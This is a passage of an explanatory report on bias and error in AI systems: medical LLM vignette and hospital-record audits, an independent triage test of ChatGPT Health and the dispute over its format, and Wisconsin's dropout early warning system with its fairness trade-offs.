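The audit also conflicts with the 2025 emergency study less than it appears to, because it tested race and sex, whereas many of the study's largest effects involved income, housing, sexuality or gender identity. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have made models more careful when a prompt states a patient's race, though they did not test this. If they are right, models could give patients of different races the same advice and still give worse advice to someone who is homeless.

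The recommended opioid dose varied much more between models than between patient groups, so a hospital's choice of product could heavily affect the dose its patients were offered. With the patient described as a White man, one model recommended the higher dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on the researchers' own computer recommended it in 6% of answers, while a fuller copy of the same model from a cloud service did so in 31%. No group of patients fared clearly worse than another.

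### When the effect shrinks

Tessler and colleagues found the largest differences in cases with an unclear diagnosis, and smaller ones when the vignette contained clearer diagnostic information. A hypothetical example shows why this might happen. Suppose an identity label multiplies the odds that a model will recommend a referral by 1.5. The label would raise the referral rate from 50% to 60% when the symptoms leave the decision evenly balanced, but only from 98% to 98.7% when they strongly favor a referral. Better information about the illness can therefore reduce the label's effect on referrals even if the model's underlying bias remains. This offers less protection in triage, when staff have to decide before most test results arrive.

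Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details can also help. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) wrote a case about a patient who had fallen, shaken uncontrollably and lost consciousness three times, but whose brain scan and recording of brain activity were normal. The patient was a male banker from Texas in one version and an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a bad smell in the other. Six models diagnosed each version ten times, first without and then with an instruction to consider the likeliest diagnosis after removing all irrelevant facts. The table shows how often they diagnosed epilepsy, which the researchers counted as correct.

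| Model | Banker, no instruction | Migrant, no instruction | Banker, with instruction | Migrant, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| All six | 58% | 13% | 68% | 42% |

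Overall accuracy rose from 36% to 55%, and the gap between the two patients fell from 45 to 27 percentage points. On average, diagnosis improved for the banker too, so the gap narrowed because it improved more for the other patient. In a second case, about changing a patient's epilepsy drugs, accuracy rose from 51% to 63% and the gap fell from 25 points to 8.

Quality and fairness improved together because the same flaw had harmed both. A patient's smell or immigration status is almost useless for judging whether she has epilepsy, so a model that relies on it makes more mistakes, most of them affecting one kind of patient. Removing the influence of such details corrects these mistakes without losing useful information, whereas removing ethnicity from the diabetes model does lose useful information.

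Results for individual models varied more than the average suggests. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse for the migrant and widened its gap from 70 points to 100. Grok 4.1's gap nearly disappeared because it now misdiagnosed the banker too, which made it worse overall. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap before the instruction because it never gave either patient the right answer.

The accuracy of 36% also comes from repeated answers to only two versions of a single case. The versions differed in sex, nationality, immigration status, job and cleanliness, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Sex may have been medically relevant, since seizures with a psychological cause can look like epilepsy and are more common in women. The researchers also didn't try a neutral instruction, such as asking the model to think again, which might have raised accuracy by itself. The result is a good reason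 to test such instructions in a particular product, but it doesn't justify trusting them without that testing.

### From vignettes to hospital records

Vignettes let researchers isolate the effect of a label, but the patients they describe are artificial. Real notes seldom open with a phrase like "a 38-year-old Black woman", and using names instead can also distort results. In the pain audit, one model seemed to rate everyone's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Young and Matthews traced most of this difference to a single name, Greg Baker, whose pain the model rated lower than that of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If they had used only one name per group, they might have mistaken the model's response to that name for racial bias.

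A vignette also gives every patient an equally thorough history. In practice, a doctor who doubts a homeless patient's account may ask fewer questions and write a shorter note, which would give the model less information. Vignette studies miss this harm. They also leave out the clinician, who might catch a bad recommendation or be persuaded by it.

Hospital records solve some of these problems. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used records of 9,346 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, including the actual complaints, vital signs and medications. Because the records were anonymous, they added invented first names, then swapped each patient's sex and name. Five models changed their urgency rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. If each case has one correct rating, the model with the highest rate, Nemotron-3-Super, must have been wrong in at least 22% of its answers.

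Frequent changes don't always amount to a bias against one sex. Nemotron's changes disfavoured men only slightly more often than women, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the lower urgency about twice as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of cases. The woman got the lower urgency in about 6.7% of cases and the man in about 5.0%, a ratio of 1.34. Most of these changes cancel out in a comparison of averages, although any patient whose urgency is rated too low can still wait too long.

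In the same audit, hiding the patient's name, age and sex reduced Gemini's rate of changed ratings to 0.5%, about what repeating the prompt would produce. Its agreement with the hospital's urgency ratings fell by only 2.3%. This fixes the problem in that model with little apparent loss of accuracy, although age can matter in an emergency, and the hospital's ratings may contain the nurses' biases. Lee and colleagues caution that hiding identity is not a general solution.

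Asking models to reason step by step had less consistent effects. In the Boston audit, it made all five models agree less with the hospital's ratings, and four of them changed their answers more often when the patient's sex changed. Lee and colleagues, who varied race and sex in 205 emergency records, found that step-by-step reasoning reduced most differences in average urgency between groups. One reasoning model, o3-mini, showed no significant differences, but a model that treats a given patient even-handedly can still write misleading teaching cases. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked o3-mini to invent patients with 18 common conditions and found strong stereotypes. Compared with US statistics, the model overstated the share who were Black by a median of 44 percentage points.

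Results from hospital records are mixed, as are those from vignettes. Young and Matthews cite a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which describing a patient as female led to a lower urgency score about 2.1% more often than describing the same patient as male. They also cite a test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real pain cases, in which race and sex had no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

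Even when a study uses real records, the patient with the swapped identity is fictional, so nobody can observe her outcome. Philip Jarrett and colleagues came closer by using patients' actual outcomes to judge which changes in priority were harmful. According to Young and Matthews, Jarrett's team found harmful changes when a record mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but none for race, language or insurance. To learn whether such changes injure people, a hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without the model's advice, and record whether clinicians followed it.

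## ChatGPT Health: a triage test that found failure without group differences

The first independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, also swapped patients' identities to see whether the advice changed. The test found no significant effect of race or sex, but the product told many people with a medical emergency to see a doctor in a day or two.

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) called it "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also said physicians had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". The product therefore included advice on urgency. OpenAI first opened it to a small group. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) put its use at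 about 40 million people a day, but that figure almost certainly counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the product within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. Three physicians then rated the urgency of each of the 60 vignettes on a four-letter scale. A meant the patient could safely stay at home, B that an appointment in the next few weeks was soon enough, C that a doctor should see the patient in a day or two, and D that the patient needed an emergency department immediately. Half the vignettes had one right answer, and the other half had two acceptable ones, such as C or D.

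The team made 16 versions of each vignette by varying four details: the patient's race, sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses. In each prompt, the team told the product to give a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence rating, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

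In cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases, but in only 35% of A cases and 48% of D cases. Its mistakes in the mildest cases were mostly harmless. It never sent those patients to an emergency department, and most of its overcautious answers came when the prompt contained no measurements. Without a test result for a sore throat, for example, it usually advised seeing a doctor to check for a bacterial infection.

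The mistakes in emergencies were more serious. In 33 of 64 responses (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended slower care than the emergency required. But those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes.

| Emergency | Responses | Sent to slower care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
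| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The asthma patient was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, an early sign that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health noted this sign in its explanation, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". No one would have spotted the error from its confidence ratings, which across the whole test averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the study.

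The team added the four textbook emergencies in the last row after a reviewer objected to the small emergency set. With these included, the product missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of the share of real emergencies it would miss, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. The same reviewer noted that the count of 960 responses overstates the size of the test, since most of the copies were nearly identical. The study firmly establishes only that ChatGPT Health nearly always underrated this asthma attack in January 2026 when required to pick one letter.

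Another test covered suicidal patients, for whom the product was supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 copies without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal ones. This was a failure, since normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line. The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) suggest that the banner was erratic, rather than inverted relative to risk as the paper describes it. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with a method in mind, 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to patients with passive thoughts.

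### The friend who said it was nothing

Of the four details the team varied, only the misleading remark had a significant effect. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, it raised the share of responses with shifted advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. The study's odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from comparing copies of the same case, whereas the raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

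Either number overstates the danger of the effect. Some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a misleading remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency slightly less often when the remark was present (13.4% against 17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance. The remarks therefore do not explain the missed asthma attacks.

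### What a non-significant difference leaves open

In those same urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency for 19 of 112 Black patients (17.0%) and 16 of 112 White patients (14.3%). It did so for 17.0% of women and 14.3% of men. Neither difference was statistically significant, which means only that chance could easily produce a gap this large in a test this small.

The interval around the gap runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. A gap of 30 points is therefore unlikely, at least in these cases, but a gap of 10 points is plausible and would matter a great deal to patients. A simple comparison of unrelated patients would need about 2,900 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 14.3% and 17.0%. Comparing copies of the same case takes fewer, but this comparison used only 14 vignettes.

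A racial difference also had little chance of appearing in most of the vignettes, because the product underrated the urgency of nearly every asthma case and almost none of the cases in the ten vignettes where C was right. The entire net gap of three responses came from the ketoacidosis vignette with measurements, where the product underrated the urgency for four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients. If race made no difference, five such errors would still split at least that unevenly about 28% of the time. The prompts mentioned race only when the patient was Black, so the study compared Black patients with patients of unstated race.

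Ramaswamy and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that the product showed "resistance to sociodemographic biases". They were more careful in their reply to the reviewers, where they attributed the wide interval to sparse events "rather than demonstrated equity".

The asthma cases show why ChatGPT Health would have failed even with a clean result on fairness. The published counts imply that it underestimated the urgency for at least 13 of the 16 Black asthma patients and at least 13 of the 16 White ones. An auditor looking only for differences between the groups would have found little to report, and a developer trying to equalise error rates would have had almost nothing to correct.

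Equal miss rates can still cause unequal harm. If one group has severe asthma attacks twice as often as another, a product that misses the same share in both will miss twice as many attacks per person in the first group. Improving how the product recognises a worsening attack would help both groups, and the first group more.

### Forced letters and free text

OpenAI objected to how the researchers tested the product. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

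OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this objection, but David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney raised a similar one. In March 2026, they argued that the answer format, not the models' ability, drove the failures. They later added a larger experiment and softened the claim in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

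The March argument relied heavily on an asthma case. Five models each answered it 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times in free text. When forced to choose, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency letter 4 times (16%), Gemini 3 Flash 6 times (24%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Forcing a choice of letter can therefore be enough to make some models fail a case that they answer correctly in free text.

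But the researchers had used LLMs, under a physician's direction, to write their own scenarios, including this asthma case. Their ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill than the one in the original study. In the later experiment, they tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on. The table shows the results for three of the formats.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies sent to slower care |
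|---|---|---|
| Original prompt with forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free text did worst, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that natural conversation fixes the triage failures. They point out that in every emergency missed in free text, the model recommended being seen the same day. The four-letter scale has no option for same-day care, which is less urgent than D but more urgent than C, and the two LLMs that graded the answers counted it as C. Many answers also told the patient to check or report something before deciding. A physician who reviewed a sample of the models' answers considered 20 of 23 safe, though the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included difficult cases. Changing the format can't settle the medical question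 of whether same-day care is soon enough for ketoacidosis, and Ramaswamy's team maintains that no experienced clinician would delay.

A more basic limit of the reply is that it never tested ChatGPT Health. The product was unavailable in Australia, so the researchers used general models, whereas the January product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They suggest comparing the 17% in their table with ChatGPT Health's record on the same four emergency vignettes, where it missed one. That comparison makes the product look better than it was, because it got the symptoms-only asthma case right in only one of 16 copies, which happens to be the copy they counted.

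Their results also support part of the original study. With the original prompt, the six models recommended slower care for the symptoms-only asthma patient in 8 of 12 responses, so the weakness was not unique to ChatGPT Health. Misleading remarks had a far larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the other models. In the symptoms-only emergencies, it recommended the emergency department in 13 of 16 copies without such a remark and in 3 of 16 with one, while GPT-5.2 recommended it every time.

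### What a model knows and what its user gets

The two teams disagree about how the results would change with real people. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because patients leave out details that a vignette includes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask for the missing details.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having one of ten medical problems at home, name the conditions it might be, and choose one of five actions ranging from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

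When the researchers gave them the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned chatbot did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher than theirs.

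Some of what the models knew never appeared in the chats. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, partly because users had left out important facts. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Conversation sometimes recovered missing facts, as Fraile Navarro's team expects, but it did so in less than half of the cases in this small sample.

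Errors also arose between the model's answer and the user's decision. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The advice could be inconsistent. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

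The trial used models that were already old when it was published, and its participants were not ill or frightened. A newer model that asks better questions might well do better. But Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do, so higher scores on such tests are weak evidence that the problem has been fixed.

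The trial also had a comparison group, which the ChatGPT Health study lacked. Telling the asthma patient to see a doctor within two days could be deadly if the patient would otherwise have gone to hospital, but might even be an improvement if the patient would have stayed at home. One of the journal's reviewers argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT. That is plausible for a stroke, but less so for an attack that has been getting slowly worse all day, which is the kind of case the product handled badly.

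### The version people use now

ChatGPT Health has changed since Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it. In July 2026 OpenAI began offering it to all adult ChatGPT users in the US, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or necessary referrals less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access. The answers have improved, but these comparisons do not measure what people did after reading them.

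A later test of lung and breathing questions is also encouraging. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The January study found 28 misses in 32 asthma responses, but it used different questions, so the difference between the two results does not measure progress. Confidence ratings remain a poor warning of triage errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underrated 23 psychiatric emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time.

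The breathing test used ordinary ChatGPT rather than the health product, but that may be closer to how people use ChatGPT for health questions. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. The July version therefore lets ChatGPT draw on connected health records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

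No independent test of the July version seems to exist yet. The January study gave good reason to suspect a defect, because the product's stated purpose included advising on urgency and it repeatedly failed at this in one dangerous illness. To show that the current product is defective, a test would have to let it ask questions and get answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, which would cost little and keep the cases comparable. A trial like Bean's would be slower, but it could also show whether people given the product make better decisions than people without it and, if large enough, whether that holds for every group.

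## Wisconsin's system for predicting which students will drop out

For about a decade, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) tried to predict which students in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15, would fail to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) was good at ranking students by risk, but nobody has reliably shown that it helped them graduate. Among students who graduated on time, it wrongly flagged a much larger share of Black students than of White students.

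### A score and a colour for every student

Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists inputs including the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test scores, along with the student's school and demographic traits. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, a summary of the news outlet's 2023 reporting, says those traits included race, gender and whether the student qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, a common marker of low income. Many teachers and principals did not know that the system used these traits.

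Each year DPI trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The models gave every student a score from 0 to 100. DPI told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. It then compared the score with a cut-off of 78.5, with a margin of error of usually about 3 points. With that margin, students below about 75.5 got a red label for high risk, students above about 81.5 got green for low risk, and those in between got yellow. Schools received the list twice a year. The models predicted graduation within four years, so a student who needed a fifth year counted the same as one who dropped out.

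DPI told PBS Wisconsin that the purpose of DEWS was "directing resources, supports and interventions toward students that may need them". It had originally wanted to do this without predictions. In 2011 it asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, but The Markup reports that Governor Scott Walker cut this money from the budget along with hundreds of millions of dollars in other school funding. DPI began piloting DEWS the next year. The system was attractive partly because it needed no data beyond what districts already had to report (Knowles, 2015, *Of Needles and Haystacks*).

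DEWS is no longer in use. Wisconsin DPI told district administrators in a letter that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs, and it removed the scores on 12 October 2023. The letter did not mention The Markup's investigation, published six months earlier. In August 2026 the DEWS page still had a notice that the department was evaluating the system's future, and in September DEWS was not on the department's menu of current dashboards. Another department page still included advice for staff to explore DEWS indicators in March 2026, probably because nobody had updated it.

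### Good ranking and frequent false alarms

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Yet Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students and concluded that the system sorted them accurately by risk. Both findings can be true. The table applies the rates that Perdomo and colleagues report to 1,000 typical students.

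| Label | Students | Did not graduate on time | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 830 | 25 | 805 |
| Yellow | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Red | 110 | 33 | 77 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |

These rounded figures imply a graduation rate slightly above the state's actual rate of about 90%. They still show that students labeled red were about ten times as likely to not graduate as students labeled green (30% versus 3%). The system's AUC was 0.80, which means it ranked a randomly chosen non-graduate as riskier than a randomly chosen graduate four times out of five.

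But 77 of the 110 students with red labels graduated on time, because failing to graduate is uncommon enough that most students at more than four times the average risk still graduate. DPI also gave red labels to more students than would fail to graduate, so even a perfect ranking would have put 42 graduates in the red group, or 38% of it. If yellow labels also count as predictions of failure, 127 of 170 predictions (75%) were wrong, which may be roughly how The Markup got its figure.

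Calling these predictions "wrong" is a little unfair. A 30% chance of not graduating is a good reason to check on a student, and a student who later graduates may still have been at risk. If a red label led to help that worked, the student would graduate and the label would count as a false alarm.

The scores themselves consistently understated students' chances of graduating. About 80% of White students with a score of about 35 graduated. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign because it left the ranking intact, and schools mainly needed a ranking. That is true for a counsellor working down a sorted list, but the error misleads a teacher who sees a 35 beside a child's name and believes DPI's explanation of what it means.

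### What the 42 points measure

The Markup's main article, *False Alarm*, reported that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students. This could mean that a larger share of the flags on Black students were wrong, or that the system flagged a larger share of the Black students who went on to graduate. The Markup's summary suggests the first meaning, since it mentions the racial gap in the same sentence as the three-quarters figure.

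The numbers only make sense as false-positive rates, not as the share of flags that were wrong. About 71% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time in 2022. If DPI had flagged Black students at random, about 71% of those flags would have been wrong, and a system with any skill would do better. If the 42-point gap were in the share of wrong flags, no more than about 29% of the flags on White students could have been wrong, and no more than about 47% of those on Hispanic students. The overall share could not then have been anywhere near three-quarters.

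The calibration results support the same conclusion. At any given score, non-White students were less likely to graduate than White students, so a flag was probably correct more often for non-White students than for White students.

A gap in false-positive rates can arise even when flags are equally reliable in every group. Suppose a share p of a group will not graduate. The system catches some of them, and for each one it catches, it also flags (1 − precision)/precision students who will graduate. Dividing these false alarms by the number of graduates gives:

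false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

In 2022, 6% of White, 18% of Hispanic and 29% of Black students did not graduate on time. The table shows what follows if precision and sensitivity are the same for all three groups.

| Group | Did not graduate on time | False-positive rate (precision 50%, sensitivity 60%) | False-positive rate (precision 30%, sensitivity 50%) |
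|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Black | 29% | 25% | 48% |

At 50% precision and 60% sensitivity, a Black student who will graduate is about six times as likely to be flagged as a White student who will graduate. The last column uses values close to the actual red label's, which had about 30% precision and caught about half of non-graduates. It gives gaps of 40 points for Black students and 18 for Hispanic students, close to the 42 and 18 that The Markup reported. The real precision and sensitivity surely differed somewhat between groups, so the match is partly luck. Still, unequal graduation rates could explain nearly all of the reported gaps.

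### Why the fairness measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova used this formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) to prove that when base rates differ between two groups, a model with equal precision in both cannot also have equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates, unless it produces no false positives.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a score predicts the risk of not graduating and is well calibrated in each group. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate, p. Now suppose that non-graduates have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that graduates have the same average score, y, in both. Then in each group:

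p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.06 for White students and 0.41 for Black students. The conditions can all hold only if every graduate scores 0 and every non-graduate scores 1, which would be perfect prediction.

Leaving race out of the model does not remove the conflict, because neither proof depends on which inputs the model uses. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) evaluates Montana's dropout system, which does not use race, poverty or disability as inputs. But Native American students in Montana are about 13 percentage points less likely to graduate than otherwise similar White students at the same school, so the system can't equalise all these measures either.

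Two complaints about racial bias in Wisconsin's DEWS called for opposite fixes. The Markup complained that DEWS raised too many false alarms about Black and Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues warned that it could push non-White students too far down the list for help. In groups where 80% of students graduated, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students had scores closer to 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White students before non-White students who needed help just as much.

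Correcting the scores would move non-White students up the list. If the number of red labels stayed the same, more of them would go to non-White students, including some who would graduate anyway, so the gap in false alarms would probably grow. Closing that gap would require a stricter standard for labelling Black students. Suppose 290 of 1,000 Black students won't graduate, and the system catches 174 of them with 174 false alarms, as in the 50% precision example. To match the White false-positive rate of about 4%, the system could raise only 27 false alarms. If a stricter cut-off had 80% precision, it would catch 109 of the students who won't graduate, and 65 students who needed help would no longer be flagged.

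Colleges that buy similar systems face the same choice but have less control. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) argues that fairness corrections to these products shift errors between groups, which changes which students a college can identify well enough to help. Vendors let colleges adjust only a few outputs and keep control of the design decisions that create the disparities. DPI could not blame a vendor, since it ran its own system and could have recalibrated the scores or changed the target.

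### Whether a red label helped

Predicting that a student will drop out is meant to get the student help in time to prevent it. To test whether the predictions did this, Perdomo and colleagues compared students with scores just below 75.5, who get a red label, to students just above it, who get a yellow one. The two groups are otherwise almost identical, so if red labels lead to effective help, the graduation rate should be higher just below the boundary.

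Among 1,888 students very close to the threshold for a red label, receiving one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). A yellow label instead of a green one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The study doesn't establish whether the 4.8-point increase was real, but an increase of that size would be worth having, as it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, therefore went too far in reporting that DEWS had "no effect" on students labelled high risk.

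The comparison could also miss some benefits, because it measures the effect of a red label against a yellow one, not the effect of having DEWS against having nothing. If counsellors gave the same attention to students with either label, or if the list prompted a school to improve its support for everyone, the comparison would show little of the benefit. It does not show what happened to the students with the lowest scores, who were far from any boundary and probably had the most to gain.

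The result was probably weak partly because the state gave schools predictions but little help acting on them. Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple School District, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, according to Perdomo and colleagues, but 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey used the predictions. DPI offered training and an action guide, though the guide left out that race, gender and lunch status were inputs.

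Trials elsewhere suggest that this problem is common. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal experiment in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students, which randomly assigned about half the schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Schools had found them difficult to put into practice. A smaller two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

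Georgia State University had better results with an advising programme built around its data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a six-year randomised trial in which the programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested data and advising together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, and results from university students may not apply to 13-year-olds. But it does show that an institution can use student data to help more students graduate when it has advisers ready to act.

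The evidence from Montana is encouraging but weaker. Clausen and colleagues found that students whose schools entered them into the system were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than comparable students who were not entered. Schools chose whether to use the system and sometimes which students to enter, so Clausen and colleagues do not interpret the difference as an effect of the system. Without adjustments for student and school characteristics, the difference was only 0.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. The association was stronger in schools that updated their data several times a year, but those schools may have been better organised. In a small survey, 39% of participating schools used no data when deciding how to help students.

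### Scoring schools instead of students

Even if the help worked, DEWS may have been more complicated than necessary for deciding which students should get it. Perdomo and colleagues trained one new model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budgets, average test scores and local incomes. DEWS gave red labels to about 11% of students, so the researchers compared the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk.

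| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

The school-based model did nearly as well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its students who left without a diploma. More than two-thirds of the students at those schools were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

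Perdomo and colleagues argue that helping the students on either list would produce the same number of extra graduates. Their test set had about 40,000 students, so each list contained about 4,400. If help raises every listed student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 220 more students would graduate, whichever list is used.

That conclusion assumes that help works equally well for a student with a 61% chance of graduating and one with a 68% chance. Suppose help instead enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate to do so. The list based on all the data contains about 1,700 such students and the school-based list about 1,400, so using the first list would produce about 215 extra graduates and using the second about 176. But students on the school-based list have better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help. Nobody has tested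 which assumption is right, and the answer probably depends on the type of help, such as tutoring or help with housing.

A school-based list also overlooks struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the students in the test were not on the list even though the detailed model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that counsellors in those schools have more time for each student who needs help. They also warn against applying their results to places with different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

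The school-based model would look worse than the detailed one by the usual measures, since it catches fewer future non-graduates and raises more false alarms. Many of those false alarms would probably be about Black and Hispanic students, who are concentrated in the schools it would select. But a school can get smaller classes or another counsellor without labelling any particular child. Perdomo told García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that this approach was also "much more actionable". It resembles the grants to struggling districts that DPI asked for in 2011, before it built DEWS.

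Mia Townsend, a Black student from the Milwaukee area, wrote in The Markup that the state should use such data to improve conditions in higher-risk areas, like those around the schools she had attended on the city's north side. Her classmate Maurice Newton wanted the school system to help students who needed a home or other essential support.

### What a false alarm costs a student

If a school tutors students who get a red label, a false alarm mainly costs the school money. A false-positive rate of 48% among Black students would then mean that many of them received tutoring they didn't need to graduate, which would hardly harm them, although it might leave less help for others. If the label brings no help but leads teachers to expect less of a student, the same rate becomes a serious racial harm.

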